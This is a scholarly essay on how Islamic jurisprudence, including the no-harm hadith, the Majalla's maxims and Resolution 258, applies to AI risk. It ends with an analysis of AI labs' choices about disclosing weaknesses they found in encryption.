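# Islamic Legal Maxims on Harm and Blocking the Means, Applied to AI Risk

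## How Islamic law approaches a new technology

Islamic law has a body of rules about harm: when a person must stop causing it, which of two harms to accept, when to forbid an innocent act because of what it leads to, and how far a ruler may regulate for the public good. Medieval jurists developed these rules by considering matters such as windows overlooking a neighbour's house and wells dug in the road. Modern jurists apply them to organ transplants, cloning and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their published work on AI concerns its existing uses. It remains largely an open question whether the rules also cover harms that have not happened, such as humans losing control of a very capable system.

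### Fiqh and the people who make it

Muslims use the word sharia for God's law itself and fiqh for jurists' interpretation of it. Fazal, in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* (2026), quotes the anthropologist Brinkley Messick, who calls sharia "divine in origin and human in interpretation". Fiqh is this human interpretation, developed over centuries by people who could be wrong and often disagreed.

Sunni jurists draw on four sources. The first is the Quran, though only several hundred of its verses bear directly on law. The second is the sunna, the Prophet Muhammad's example, which jurists know through hadith, reports of what he said and did. The third is consensus, which settles a point when all the qualified jurists of a generation agree on it, but such points make up less than one per cent of classical law. The fourth is analogy, which extends a ruling to a new case that shares its cause.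 For example, jurists forbid other intoxicants because the Quran forbids wine and wine intoxicates. The effort of reaching a ruling from these sources is called ijtihad. Most hadith came down through one or a few transmitters, and jurists accepted that such reports yield only probable knowledge, so it is normal for a jurist to act on probability.

The four Sunni schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, each have their own methods and authoritative books, and they recognise one another as legitimate. A fifth school, the Zahiri, followed the apparent meaning of the texts and rejected analogy. It died out as an institution, but people still read its arguments. Twelver Shia jurists treat the sayings of their twelve imams as authoritative alongside those of the Prophet, and they use reason where Sunnis use analogy.

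Jurists of all these schools sort acts into five classes: obligatory, recommended, neutral, discouraged and forbidden. Omitting an obligatory act or committing a forbidden one is a sin. Avoiding a discouraged act is better, but committing one is not a sin. Because the classes apply to acts, different uses of one device can receive different rulings. In 2025, for example, Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, said that a jurist may use AI to research a legal question but may not leave the answer to the machine.

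A ruling's force depends on who gives it. A fatwa is a jurist's answer to a question. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (d. 1285) compared the mufti, who gives the answer, to a translator explaining a patron's words to people who do not understand them. As Fazal explains, the questioner is free to accept or reject the fatwa. A judge's ruling, by contrast, binds the parties. The distinction is less clear in practice because many states now appoint their muftis. In a paper for a conference on AI that Egypt's fatwa authority held in August 2025, the mufti of Chad took "mufti" today to mean a jurist with a state appointment.

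Councils are a modern addition. Muftis train in the religious sciences, so when questions about stem cells and transplants arose, they needed scientists' help to understand the facts accurately. Jurists turned to collective ijtihad, in which a group of them hears experts and agrees on one text. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an organ of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, works this way. Its resolutions carry more weight than one mufti's opinion, but courts and governments can choose whether to follow them.

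### Legal maxims and the Majalla

Islamic jurists apply the maxim "certainty is not overruled by doubt" to unrelated cases. If a man knows that he has washed for prayer and later wonders whether he has since lost that purity, they treat him as still pure. If a traveller disappears, they treat him as alive, and his heirs may not divide his property until somebody proves his death.

The standard definition of a legal maxim (qa'ida fiqhiyya), which goes back to the Shafi'i jurist al-Subki (d. 1370), is "a general rule which applies to all or most of its related particulars". Kamali's *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2006) describes the maxims as a late product. Jurists first answered particular questions, others later reduced the accumulated answers to principles, and later writers refined the wording. Some wordings are much older. Dar al-Ifta's *Islamic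 Legal Maxims* gives two that come from the Prophet himself, including "entitlement assumes liability". Most accounts rank five maxims above the rest. One concerns certainty and doubt, and the others hold that harm must be eliminated, that intentions determine how to judge acts, that hardship brings relief, and that custom counts in judgment.

*Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī's Jurisprudence and Fatwas* (Shaham, 2020) reports that collections of legal maxims multiplied in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, above all among Shafi'is. It describes Shafi'i works of legal theory as so entangled with theology and logic that lesser jurists were giving up on fatwas altogether. Maxims offered these jurists a simpler way to answer new questions.

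The best-known list of maxims opens the Majalla, the civil code that the Ottoman Empire issued in parts between 1869 and 1876. The empire had set up new state courts whose judges knew too little fiqh to use the old manuals. For these judges, a commission under the statesman Ahmed Cevdet Pasha set out Hanafi law on sale, hire, agency, evidence and similar subjects in 1,851 numbered articles in Turkish. *Legal Maxims in Ottoman Law (Literature and Functions)* (Yılmaz, 2025) dates the introduction's entry into force to 20 April 1869. Article 1 defines fiqh, and Articles 2 to 100 state ninety-nine maxims, a number the commission presumably chose to match the names of God. Sixty-five of them also appear in a list by the Ottoman jurist Khadimi (d. 1762). Most of Articles 19 to 31 deal with harm and necessity. In Article 1, which Fandom's *Al-Majalla al Ahkam al Adaliyyah* gives in English, the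 drafters conceded that a few of the maxims have exceptions when taken singly, but they thought this did no damage because the rules are "closely interrelated".

### Whether a maxim can decide a case

Jurists disagree about how much a maxim proves. A maxim that restates the Quran or a hadith shares the authority of that text, and there is little dispute about it. The disagreement is mainly about maxims that jurists derived themselves. Kamali holds that these are persuasive but not binding on a judge or jurist, and Shaham finds the same view among modern jurists generally. The reason is that a maxim is true of most cases, and the maxim alone cannot show whether a new case is an exception. Al-Shatibi (d. 1388) answered that exceptions do not overturn a general rule, because scattered particulars never add up to a rival rule. His answer defends the maxim as a generalisation, but it does not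 help a jurist decide whether a new case is an exception.

Several earlier jurists had given the maxims a larger role. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085) argued that if no jurist capable of independent judgment were left, people could adapt the law to new situations from maxims alone. He meant maxims that anyone could easily find in the Quran and hadith, so his position was closer to that of the moderns than it first appears. Al-Qarafi went further and ranked the universal maxims with legal theory as a source of law. He held that nobody could overturn a judge's decision in an unprecedented case unless the decision contradicted them. In the seventeenth century, the Ottoman jurist Nazirzade alphabetized maxims so that he could cite them as evidence in his fatwas, and Khadimi later listed them among the secondary proofs of the law.

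The Majalla's commission was more cautious. In its report, it barred judges from deciding on a maxim alone, without a clear statement from the school's books, and the Ottoman Court of Appeal ruled the same way. Some courts and muftis cited maxims anyway. Yılmaz reads the resulting position as a two-step procedure in which a jurist may reach a conclusion from a maxim but must then find support for it in existing law.

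Finding support for a ruling on a new technology is difficult because the old books contain no ruling on the technology itself. The jurist can look for the nearest decided case or rely on a maxim that repeats scripture. The maxim that harm must be eliminated offers strong support because it derives from a well-known hadith. The maxim that averting harm comes before securing benefit is the jurists' own formulation. They broadly agree on it, but on the modern view, an argument about AI that rests on it alone is only a suggestion.

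### The presumption of permissibility

A jurist assessing anything new starts from the maxim that the norm for things is permissibility (al-asl fi'l-ashya' al-ibaha). Kamali's two main proofs for it are Quran 2:29, in which God creates everything on earth for people's benefit, and a hadith in which the Prophet explains that whatever God has left unmentioned is forgiven. In a passage translated in TROID's *The Principle of Permissibility*, the Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) applied the maxim to commerce: people may buy, sell and lease as they wish, just as they may eat and drink what they like, so long as the thing is not unlawful. Acts of worship, however, need a text to support them, so a Muslim may presume that owning a radio is permissible but not that praying behind an imam on the radio is.

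Shia scholars also argued over the starting point. Ibn Babawayh (d. 991) began from the words "Everything is permitted". His pupil al-Mufid (d. 1022) corrected him in *On Prohibition and Permission (Al-Hazr wa 'l-Ibahah)*. Al-Mufid wrote that we can know by reason alone that some things, such as injustice, are forbidden, but that we can learn about everything else only from a text. He put in this second group acts that may corrupt on one occasion and do good on another, a description that fits most technologies.

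For a new device, the presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. The Majalla's articles, as translated in *Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence*, show how such a burden works in an ordinary lawsuit. Article 8 presumes that a person is free from liability. If one person destroys another's goods and they dispute the value, the court accepts the destroyer's figure unless the owner proves a higher one. Article 76 requires evidence from the party who affirms a claim, but only an oath from the party who denies it. Under Article 74, "no weight is attached to mere supposition". Applied to a machine, these rules mean that anyone who wants it forbidden must produce a text that covers it or evidence of the harm it does, and its maker need not prove it harmless.

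The commission wrote those articles for disputes about property and contracts. The permissibility maxim is general, but the detailed rules of evidence apply to a new technology only by analogy. The presumption governs what people may do while evidence is missing, and does not establish that something is safe. This is tolerable for most goods, since the buyer of a defective car, for example, can revoke the sale. It would be much less tolerable for an irreversible harm, where the proof might arrive at the same time as the damage. Raising this difficulty about advanced AI extends the presumption beyond the cases for which jurists framed it.

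### Resolution 258

A jurist then weighs maslaha, a benefit the law recognises, against mafsada, a harm or corruption the law is meant to prevent. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) tied maslaha to the preservation of five things: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. An advantage such as a swindler's profit therefore does not count.

Both the presumption and the weighing appear in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which its council adopted at a session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. The council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

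1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. AI must bring benefit and keep harm away.
3. It may not insult or abuse any belief, any religion or its symbols.
4. It has to keep information safe and respect rights and freedoms, both public and private.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

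The second condition, that AI must bring benefit and prevent harm, is hard to reconcile with the default that AI is permissible until somebody shows otherwise. Under the default, the objector has to prove harm, but the condition might require a developer to prove benefit and the prevention of harm first. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy did not settle who has to prove what, how likely a harm must be before it overrides the permission, or who should check.

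The resolution does not address catastrophic risk. Its opening clause grants that AI is "not without potential harms", and its fifth condition is broad enough to cover a system that endangers a whole society, but the wording doesn't show whether the members had such a system in mind. Allam's paper for the session, which Fazal examines at length, suggests more familiar worries. Allam gave rulings for the use of AI in medicine, finance, industry, services and education. He weighed benefits against harms, and discussed blocking the means, the doctrine that forbids a lawful act because it leads to a forbidden one, in connection with digital harm and online crime. Fazal notes that the whole approach depends on how AI is used. The council made two recommendations, a study of whether AI can have legal personality and specialised symposiums on AI, its development and its ethics, which give it an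 occasion to return to the subject.

Allam's examples are mostly present harms, meaning harms that have already happened to somebody, such as a fraud, a leak of private data or a wrong fatwa from a chatbot. A speculative harm has not yet occurred, and informed people dispute how likely it is. Loss of human control over AI is the main example. Such a harm may be enormous, since "speculative" refers to the evidence for it and not its size. Someone who objects to a speculative harm has no victim or damage to show, only arguments about likelihood, and must persuade jurists who give no weight to mere supposition that these arguments amount to more than that.

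## The no-harm hadith and what it forbids

The maxim that harm must be eliminated comes from a saying of the Prophet, *la darar wa la dirar*, usually translated roughly as "no harm and no returning harm". The Arabic has no verb, so a reader cannot tell from the grammar alone whether God forbids harm, denies that his law contains any, or requires compensation for it. Jurists have argued for all three readings. Some of them would better support a government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI system.

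### Transmission and grading

Malik ibn Anas (d. 795), the founder of the Maliki school, recorded the hadith in his *Muwatta*, one of the oldest surviving books of hadith and law. His chain of transmitters runs from Amr ibn Yahya to Amr's father and then directly to the Prophet, without naming the Companion who heard the Prophet say it. Hadith scholars call such a chain mursal and trust it less because they cannot vet the unnamed transmitter. The Syrian scholar al-Nawawi (d. 1277) included the hadith as number 32 in his *Forty Hadith of an-Nawawi*, named the Companion as Abu Sa'id al-Khudri, and cited Ibn Majah (d. 887) and al-Daraqutni (d. 995) for the complete chain. The citation of Ibn Majah appears to be a mistake. Hadith Unlocked's *Forty Ḥadīth of Nawawī* traces Ibn Majah's version to a different Companion, Ubada ibn al-Samit, and *Business Transactions*, a chapter of hadith on trade,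 credits Ibn Majah with another version from Ibn Abbas.

Al-Nawawi graded the hadith hasan, or fair, one level below sound, because its chains of transmission make up for one another's weaknesses. According to Islam.wiki's *Commentary on the Forty Hadith of al-Nawawi*, the Hanbali scholar Ibn Rajab (d. 1393), who wrote a well-known commentary on the same collection, reached the same conclusion. A note in *Business Transactions* calls the hadith sound because so many Companions and routes support it. Twelver jurists are at least as confident. WikiShia's *Rule of No Harm* reports that Ali al-Sistani, a leading Twelver authority, counted eight reports containing the sentence: four in Sunni collections, three in Twelver ones and one in an Ismaili author's book. Fakhr al-Muhaqqiqin, a medieval Twelver jurist, thought there were too many reports on the subject for anyone to have invented them.

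### Darar and dirar

Jurists generally take darar to mean a loss of property, life or reputation. Dirar comes from the same root, and commentators have long wondered why the Prophet used both words. According to Islam.wiki, Ibn Habib thought the Prophet was repeating himself for emphasis. Others object that a second word ought to add some meaning. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah collect their proposals in *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims*. The usual translation follows the reading that darar is harm someone initiates and dirar is harm done in return. Some jurists take darar as unintended harm and dirar as deliberate harm. Others say that darar benefits someone, while dirar benefits no one. The remaining proposals distinguish one harm from several, or a noun from a verb.

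Ruhollah Khomeini (d. 1989), the jurist who led Iran's 1979 revolution, looked to the Quran for the meaning of dirar. Mousavi Bojnourdi and Nayebzadeh's Persian article *A New Birth in Fiqh in Light of the Breadth of the No-Harm Rule* (2020–21) follows his search through six verses. He found no case where dirar meant mutual or retaliatory harm. In most of the verses it meant putting people in a difficult position and making their lives hard, whereas darar usually referred to loss of property or bodily harm.

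The choice between readings matters less than it may seem, because the hadith forbids what both words describe. Sabah (2014), in the Arabic article *The Maxim "Harm Must Be Removed"*, lists five ways of distinguishing the two words and concludes that the law intends all five. The retaliatory reading does add a practical rule that someone whose property is destroyed may claim compensation but may not destroy the offender's property in return. Al-Anazi (2026), in *The Rule of Harm and Its Applications to AI Crimes*, accepts this rule except for bodily injury, for which the law itself provides retaliation. By the same logic, though Al-Anazi does not discuss the case, a company hit by an AI-driven hack could sue the attacker but not wreck the attacker's servers.

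### Samura's palm tree

The best-known application of the sentence concerns Samura ibn Jundab, who owned a palm tree in another man's garden. The fullest versions are in *al-Kafi*, the hadith collection of the Twelver scholar al-Kulayni (d. 941), and Thaqalayn's *Causing Losses (Dirar)* gives them in Arabic and English. The garden's owner, one of the Ansar (the people of Medina who had taken in the Prophet and his followers), lived there with his family. Samura walked through to his tree whenever he liked. The owner complained that Samura kept catching the family off guard and asked him to announce himself. Samura answered that he needed no permission to use his own path.

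The owner went to the Prophet, who told Samura to ask before entering. Samura refused. In one version the Prophet then offered to buy the tree and kept raising the price. In another he offered a tree elsewhere, then two, and so on up to ten. Finally he offered a tree in paradise, and Samura refused that too. The Prophet called him a harmful man, spoke the sentence about harm, ordered the tree uprooted and thrown to him, and told him to plant it wherever he wanted.

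Nobody in the story disputes that Samura owned the tree or had a right of way to it. He used the path for its ordinary purpose but lost it because of how he used it. He damaged nothing, but the family lost their ease and privacy at home, so the harm that defeats a lawful right need not be physical or financial.

The order of the remedies also matters. The Prophet removed the tree only after proposing that Samura knock before entering, sell the tree or exchange it. Knocking would have been easy, and it would have let Samura keep the tree in the garden. The case therefore supports removing a lawful thing when its owner rejects every milder solution, but it gives much less support to a regulator who would ban something at the first complaint.

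The same chapter of *al-Kafi* contains a stranger example. A man bought a sick camel for ten dirhams, and a second man paid two dirhams for a share consisting of its head and skin. The camel recovered and became far more valuable. The second man refused a fifth of the new price and demanded the head and skin, which meant killing the animal. Ja'far al-Sadiq (d. 765), the sixth Twelver imam, called this demand dirar and said the fifth satisfied the man's right. The literal terms of the bargain favoured him, but al-Sadiq did not let him enforce them at his partner's expense.

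Sunni evidence for the palm tree story is thinner. *Sunan Abi Dawud 3636* has a similar account, in which the Prophet calls Samura a nuisance and orders the uprooting, but it omits the no-harm sentence. Hadith critics also grade this version weak because its transmitter, Muhammad al-Baqir, never heard anything from Samura. Al-Baqir is also the fifth Twelver imam and the source of the versions in *al-Kafi*. Since Twelvers treat an imam's word as authoritative, they don't consider the missing link between him and Samura a defect.

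Sunni jurists could still apply the sentence itself to owners, but they disagreed about how far. Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855), the founder of the Hanbali school, held that a person must stop a harmful act and that the ruler should compel anyone who refuses. One of his examples, which Islam.wiki reports from Ibn Rajab, is that an owner must cover an opening that overlooks a neighbour's house. The Malikis come close to this view. Hanafis restrict an owner's use of wholly owned property only when the harm is clear and great, and Shafi'is generally do not restrict it at all. A Hanbali regulator could therefore restrict a company's use of its own model on much slighter grounds than a Shafi'i regulator could.

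### What the sentence does to other rules

Twelver jurists have debated what legal effect the no-harm sentence has. None of the four main readings was written with AI in mind, so applying them to AI extends them. Suppose a company owns a model that writes very convincing scam messages, and the law lets owners use their property as they please.

Murtada al-Ansari (d. 1864) read the sentence as denying that Islamic law contains any harmful ruling, so it overrides other rulings wherever they do harm. If washing with water would injure someone, that person no longer has a duty to wash before prayer. If a buyer badly cheats a seller over the price, the sale no longer binds the seller. Mousavi Bojnourdi and Nayebzadeh report that al-Ansari also used the sentence to create liability, reasoning that a rule excusing the wrongdoer from payment would itself be harmful. A regulator who followed him could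 treat the company's freedom to run the scam model as void to the extent that it hurts people, without waiting for a new law.

Al-Ansari himself saw that if the sentence cancels harmful rulings, it seems to have more exceptions than applications. Fasting, alms, holy war and criminal punishment all involve some loss or hardship, yet the law imposes them. He replied that these all fall outside the sentence as a single category, burdens that the law expressly lays down. Khomeini was not convinced, because someone hearing the sentence would have no way of knowing about that category.

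Sarwari writes in *Non-Existent Matters in the Domain Principle of Nonmaleficence* that jurists agree the no-harm rule applies to existing rulings but disagree about whether it applies where no ruling exists. This dispute matters a great deal for new technology. If no ruling makes AI developers liable for a certain kind of damage, some jurists would say the no-harm rule has nothing to cancel.

The seventeenth-century jurist Fadil Tuni took the sentence to mean that there is no uncompensated harm in Islam. On his reading, anyone who causes a loss must compensate for it, and a compensated loss no longer counts as a loss. This would support a regulator who wants the scam model's victims to get their money back, and might justify requiring the company to hold insurance. But it gives no obvious reason to stop a company that is willing to pay, and it is inadequate for deaths and other harms that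 money cannot repair.

Shaykh al-Shari'a al-Isfahani (d. 1920) read the sentence only as a ban on people harming one another. On this reading, the company would be committing a sin, and a regulator could enforce the ban. But according to the contemporary jurist Nasir Makarim Shirazi, whom WikiShia cites, the sentence then no longer works as a general rule across the law. It becomes one prohibition among many, with no automatic priority when it conflicts with another ruling, so jurists must decide between the two on other grounds.

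Khomeini agreed that the sentence forbids harm, but he held that the Prophet issued it as a ruler and not as God's law. *A Study of Jurists' Views on the No-Harm Rule* (Jaza'iri and Burhani, 2019–20, in Persian) sets out his argument. The Prophet had three roles: he delivered God's law, governed, and judged disputes. When a report says that he "decreed" or "ordered" something, it normally describes an act of government or judgment, whereas "said" normally introduces God's law. Sunni versions of the no-harm report use "decreed". Khomeini saw no legal dispute for a judge to settle in Samura's case, since both men knew who owned what, so he concluded that the Prophet spoke as a ruler protecting one subject from another.

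On this reading, the sentence limits only owners' power over their property and does not apply to washing or fasting. This narrow scope matters little for AI policy, because regulators want to limit owners' power. If later governments inherit the same authority, as Khomeini believed they do, a state could order the scam model taken down much as the Prophet ordered the tree uprooted. But this reading depends on a legitimate ruler who chooses to act. A private citizen could not use the sentence to show that a contract or permission had lapsed.

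Khomeini's argument from wording is weaker than his argument from the story. In both of al-Kulayni's versions of the palm tree case, the Prophet "said" that there is no harm and no harming. In another report in that chapter, about surplus water in the desert, he "decreed" that nobody should withhold it and then "said" the same sentence. The uprooting is better evidence because it fits a ruler's order to stop harassing a neighbour, whereas a statement that Islamic law contains no harmful rulings would be an odd reason to dig up a tree.

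Jaza'iri and Burhani try to reconcile the readings. They think Khomeini is right if the rule rests on Samura's story, but that every reading is acceptable if it rests on reason, which condemns all injustice. Hosseinzadeh Yazdi (2012), in the Persian article *A Study of the Political Consequences of the No-Harm Rule*, also prefers a rational basis because it can combine the view of the rule as a ruler's command with the view that it overrides other rulings. This argument may be incomplete. Reason can show that harming people is wrong, which supports al-Isfahani's prohibition, but al-Ansari's conclusion that a binding sale stops binding needs a further argument.

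### Whether exposing people to risk is harm

Samura's neighbours were already suffering when they complained, but a dangerous AI system may hurt nobody for years. The no-harm hadith would be of little use against such a system if it could be applied only after someone was hurt.

Semida, Al-Rawe and colleagues (2026), in *From Remedial to Preventive Justice*, argue that the law does not have to wait for harm to occur. They say Islamic law holds people responsible for exposing others to risk, and that carelessness in a trade or profession can trigger liability before any damage. Their best evidence comes from disputes between neighbours. Jurists would stop a man from doing something on his own land if it was certain or likely to cause his neighbour serious harm, for instance by bringing down a wall or letting water leak through. Judges could halt the activity or require precautions. The article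 proposes a similar statute that would let judges order precautions against an imminent or unlawful threat and fine anyone who disobeyed. It would also let consumer and environmental groups sue before anyone is hurt.

The neighbour cases show that a judge may stop a risky act, but not that the neighbour can collect compensation while his wall is still standing. The article uses "liability" for both the order to stop and the compensation. It also acknowledges that such preventive mechanisms still need testing in practice.

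Muhsin and colleagues write that jurists count something as harm only if it is real and excessive, results from infringement, arbitrary conduct or negligence, and affects a legitimate interest. A bare risk seems to fail the requirement that harm be real. Yet they also write that the law restricts activities that impose risks on others, and that the no-harm hadith is chiefly about preventing harm before it occurs. These statements can both be true if a risk is a reason to intervene without itself being a harm. Djafer (2025), in *Rulings on Harm and Its Rules in Islamic Fiqh*, similarly holds that people must prevent a harm they anticipate, and that compensation becomes an issue once it has happened. Djafer also holds that people may not expose themselves to the risk of illness or injury, so it is hard to see how they could be free to expose others.

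*Al-Kafi* preserves two attempts to turn prevention into a workable rule. When landowners asked about springs that might drain one another, al-Sadiq answered that digging does no harm in hard ground but does in soft ground, and he set a distance of a thousand cubits between springs. A later imam, Hasan al-Askari (d. 874), answered a similar question about underground canals by writing that the distance should be whatever kept one canal from harming the other. A digger can know in advance what al-Sadiq's rule requires, although its chain of transmission includes an unnamed man. Al-Askari's rule is more flexible, but somebody has to predict how digging will affect the water.

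Al-Anazi applies the no-harm rule directly to AI and divides it into a preventive duty and a remedial one. The remedial duty falls on human beings. A person who owns and benefits from an AI system must pay for the damage it does if he has overstepped his rights or been negligent, for example by ignoring a warning signal from the machine when he could have stepped in. The preventive duty requires organisations to secure their systems against intrusion before anything happens, and an organisation that can protect them but does not has already failed in its duty. Al-Anazi would also forbid unrestricted use of self-driving cars and drones until their software can match human judgement and reactions in an emergency.

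Most of the crimes in the study are familiar, such as bank theft, fraud, spying, piracy and the grooming of children. The published Arabic contains two lines, apparently left over from a chatbot, that offer the author a "unique" rewording of a passage, so the study's exact wording is not very reliable. Its main distinction, between a duty to prevent and a duty to pay, agrees with the other sources.

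### A dangerous release that hurts nobody

None of these works considers a developer who takes a serious risk that happens to cause no harm, so the following example extends their reasoning. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model gives amateurs real help breaking into hospital networks, and the developer releases it without safeguards. A year later the developer withdraws the model, and no attack has taken place.

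Nobody can claim compensation, because there is no loss to measure. This follows from Tuni's reading and from al-Anazi's account of liability, and the neighbour cases do not contradict it. But during that year, a judge who thought an attack likely could have ordered the developer to withdraw the model, treating the developer like the man whose building work threatened his neighbour's wall. How likely the attack had to be is a separate dispute that could decide the case, because according to Islam.wiki, one limit on the hadith is that the law overlooks things that seldom happen.

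The developer also did wrong on the day of the release, if al-Anazi's duty of security covers those who publish systems as well as those who run them. The developer could have provided protection and chose not to, and a year without damage does not change that. Al-Anazi does not explain what penalty applies when the failure causes no damage. A fine would probably have to come from the ruler's general power to regulate.

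Khomeini's reading of dirar suggests that there may have been victims after all. If hospitals knew about the model, they may have taken systems offline, postponed treatment and paid for emergency defences. Strangers would then have caused them hardship, much as Samura did to the family in the garden. Muhsin and colleagues note that some jurists also count emotional distress as harm. But this argument applies only to risks that people know about. If the developer had kept the test results secret, the hospitals would have been in just as much danger without suffering hardship, and it would be perverse to treat the developer more leniently for its secrecy.

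A fixed rule avoids that result. If the state had required safeguards before release, the developer would have broken the rule by releasing without them, whether or not an attack followed, just as someone breaks the rule by digging within a thousand cubits in soft ground. Under a standard like al-Askari's, which asks only that one party not harm the other, the developer could point to a year without an attack, and the regulator would have to show that this was luck.

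## Choosing between harms

Stopping one harm often causes another. If a judge orders a developer to withdraw a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks, hospital staff who used it to find weaknesses in those networks lose it too. Jurists have maxims for cases where every option harms someone. These are fairly easy to apply when the choice is between losing a ship's cargo and losing its crew, but harder to apply to AI, partly because a developer can use the same reasoning to justify building a system it considers dangerous.

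### The maxims in the Majalla

The table uses the wording of *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English text of the Majalla based on the work of C. A. Hooper. This text translates darar as "injury". The case of the physician comes from the Majalla, the case of the thief from Kamali, and the other cases from Muhsin and colleagues.

| Article | Wording | Classical case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | "Injury is removed" | The authorities make a hoarder sell his goods at a reasonable price. |
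| 21 | "Necessity renders prohibited things permissible" | If only wine can save someone's life, that person must drink it. |
| 22 | "Necessity is estimated by the extent thereof" | The same person may drink only as much as survival requires. |
| 25 | "An injury cannot be removed by the commission of a similar injury" | In a famine, a starving person may not hand over his food to someone equally hungry. |
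| 26 | "A private injury is tolerated in order to ward off a public injury" | An incompetent physician may not practise. |
| 27 | "Severe injury is removed by lesser injury" | Sailors throw cargo overboard to save the people on the ship. |
| 31 | "Injury is removed as far as possible" | Someone who can stop a thief with a stick may not use a sword. |

Articles 28 and 29 restate Article 27. Under Article 30, averting harm takes priority over securing benefit. Article 31 has a second meaning besides the one in the thief's case. Muhsin and colleagues take it to require that someone who cannot prevent all of a harm still prevent as much of it as they can.

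Muhsin and colleagues also write that a person facing two equal harms may choose either, which seems to contradict Article 25. The two rules are compatible if Article 25 forbids starting a new harm to end an old one, while the free choice applies to someone who already faces two harms and must suffer one. Jurists disagreed even about that situation. Suppose attackers force a man to choose between jumping off a cliff and being killed by them. Abu Hanifa (d. 767), the founder of the Hanafi school, let him choose. His pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani evidently thought it mattered who killed him, even though he would die either way. They said that he must not jump, because jumping is too much like suicide.

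Muhsin and colleagues rank the five things on al-Ghazali's list to decide which of two harms is greater, with religion first, the body second and property last. This is why the cargo is thrown overboard to save lives. The ranking does not let people freely sacrifice one life for another. Nobody may kill an innocent person even under threat of death, and al-Ghazali's well-known exception, for captives whom an enemy army uses as a shield, has strict conditions.

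In the Quran, Moses follows a mysterious teacher named Khidr, who knocks a hole in a boat so that a king who seizes every sound vessel will leave it alone. Khidr also kills a boy who would have brought grief to his believing parents. Muhsin and colleagues cite both acts as examples of choosing the lesser harm. The killing is the harder case, and it is a poor precedent for people who can only guess at the future, because Khidr acts on knowledge that God has given him.

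Under Article 26, one person may have to bear a loss for the sake of many, but the many may owe that person compensation. Al-Shatibi held that if someone's land is used to build a mosque, they must receive other land or money. Article 33 applies the same idea to necessity. A hungry man may eat someone else's bread, but he has to pay for it later.

The Majalla does not arrange these articles as a procedure. Muhsin and colleagues put prevention first, then removal, then reduction. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, set priorities among AI problems by how many people they affect, how severe and how certain they are, and whether alternatives exist. A jurist could combine these ideas into five questions, taken in order:

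1. Can anyone remove the harm without causing another? If so, there is no dilemma.
2. Whose harm is it? A person's own loss counts for less than the public's, but nobody may escape death by killing someone else.
3. Which harm is graver?
4. If they are equally grave, which affects more people?
5. If the choice is still close, which harm can people undo?

The fifth question, whether a harm can be undone, has the least support in the sources. It fits the classical cases, since an owner can patch a boat or replace a cargo. AbuTaleb and colleagues warn that a technology's harms are much harder to undo once it is entrenched, but neither they nor the Majalla treats reversibility as a separate test.

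### A weakness in the internet's encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described a real choice of this kind. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, were not publishing their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

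A laboratory in this position can publish what it knows, keep silent, or tell a government. Jurists developed their maxims for very different cases, so applying them to this choice extends them.

The remedy for the harm is for everyone to move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed, but under Article 7 of the Majalla a harm may not continue just because it is old. Moving takes time, however, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The dilemma therefore concerns the period before most systems have moved.

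A laboratory that stays silent about a discovery loses credit for it, but this is a private loss, and it carries little weight under Article 26. Sometimes publication is harmless. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic had no public harm to weigh against publishing.

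Publishing or withholding the December findings could harm the public. Publishing the method would help attackers before defenders could respond. Withholding it would leave people relying on encryption that somebody else might learn to break. Both harms could reach almost everyone online, so the choice depends less on the number of victims than on how soon an outsider could make the same discovery. Two companies made such findings separately within months, which suggests that this may happen soon.

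Reversibility favours withholding the method at first, because a laboratory can publish later but cannot take back a publication. Silence may still cause permanent damage, since an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available.

Telling a government about a weakness helps if the government repairs it. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which took the lead here, breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. If it used them to spy, some users would be safer at the expense of others, which Article 25 would forbid if the harms were similar. Soghoian would rather brief independent cryptographers and let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian standards, speak for the government. More people could then help with repairs, but each of them could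 also leak the method. That risk is serious, since VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The maxims therefore support a middle course, in which the laboratory tells the people who can repair the damage, announces that a problem exists, explains how to avoid it, and withholds the method. This is close to what happened. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades and that eight technology companies backed the call.

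Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms, which is harder to defend. Experts began guessing, and Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might concern a common kind of elliptic-curve encryption. Bitcoin plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Article 22 would allow only as much secrecy as the danger requires, which clearly includes keeping the method secret. If the algorithms were named, administrators would know what to replace first, but attackers would also know where to look. If experts can already work out the names, keeping them secret protects people less and still causes confusion.

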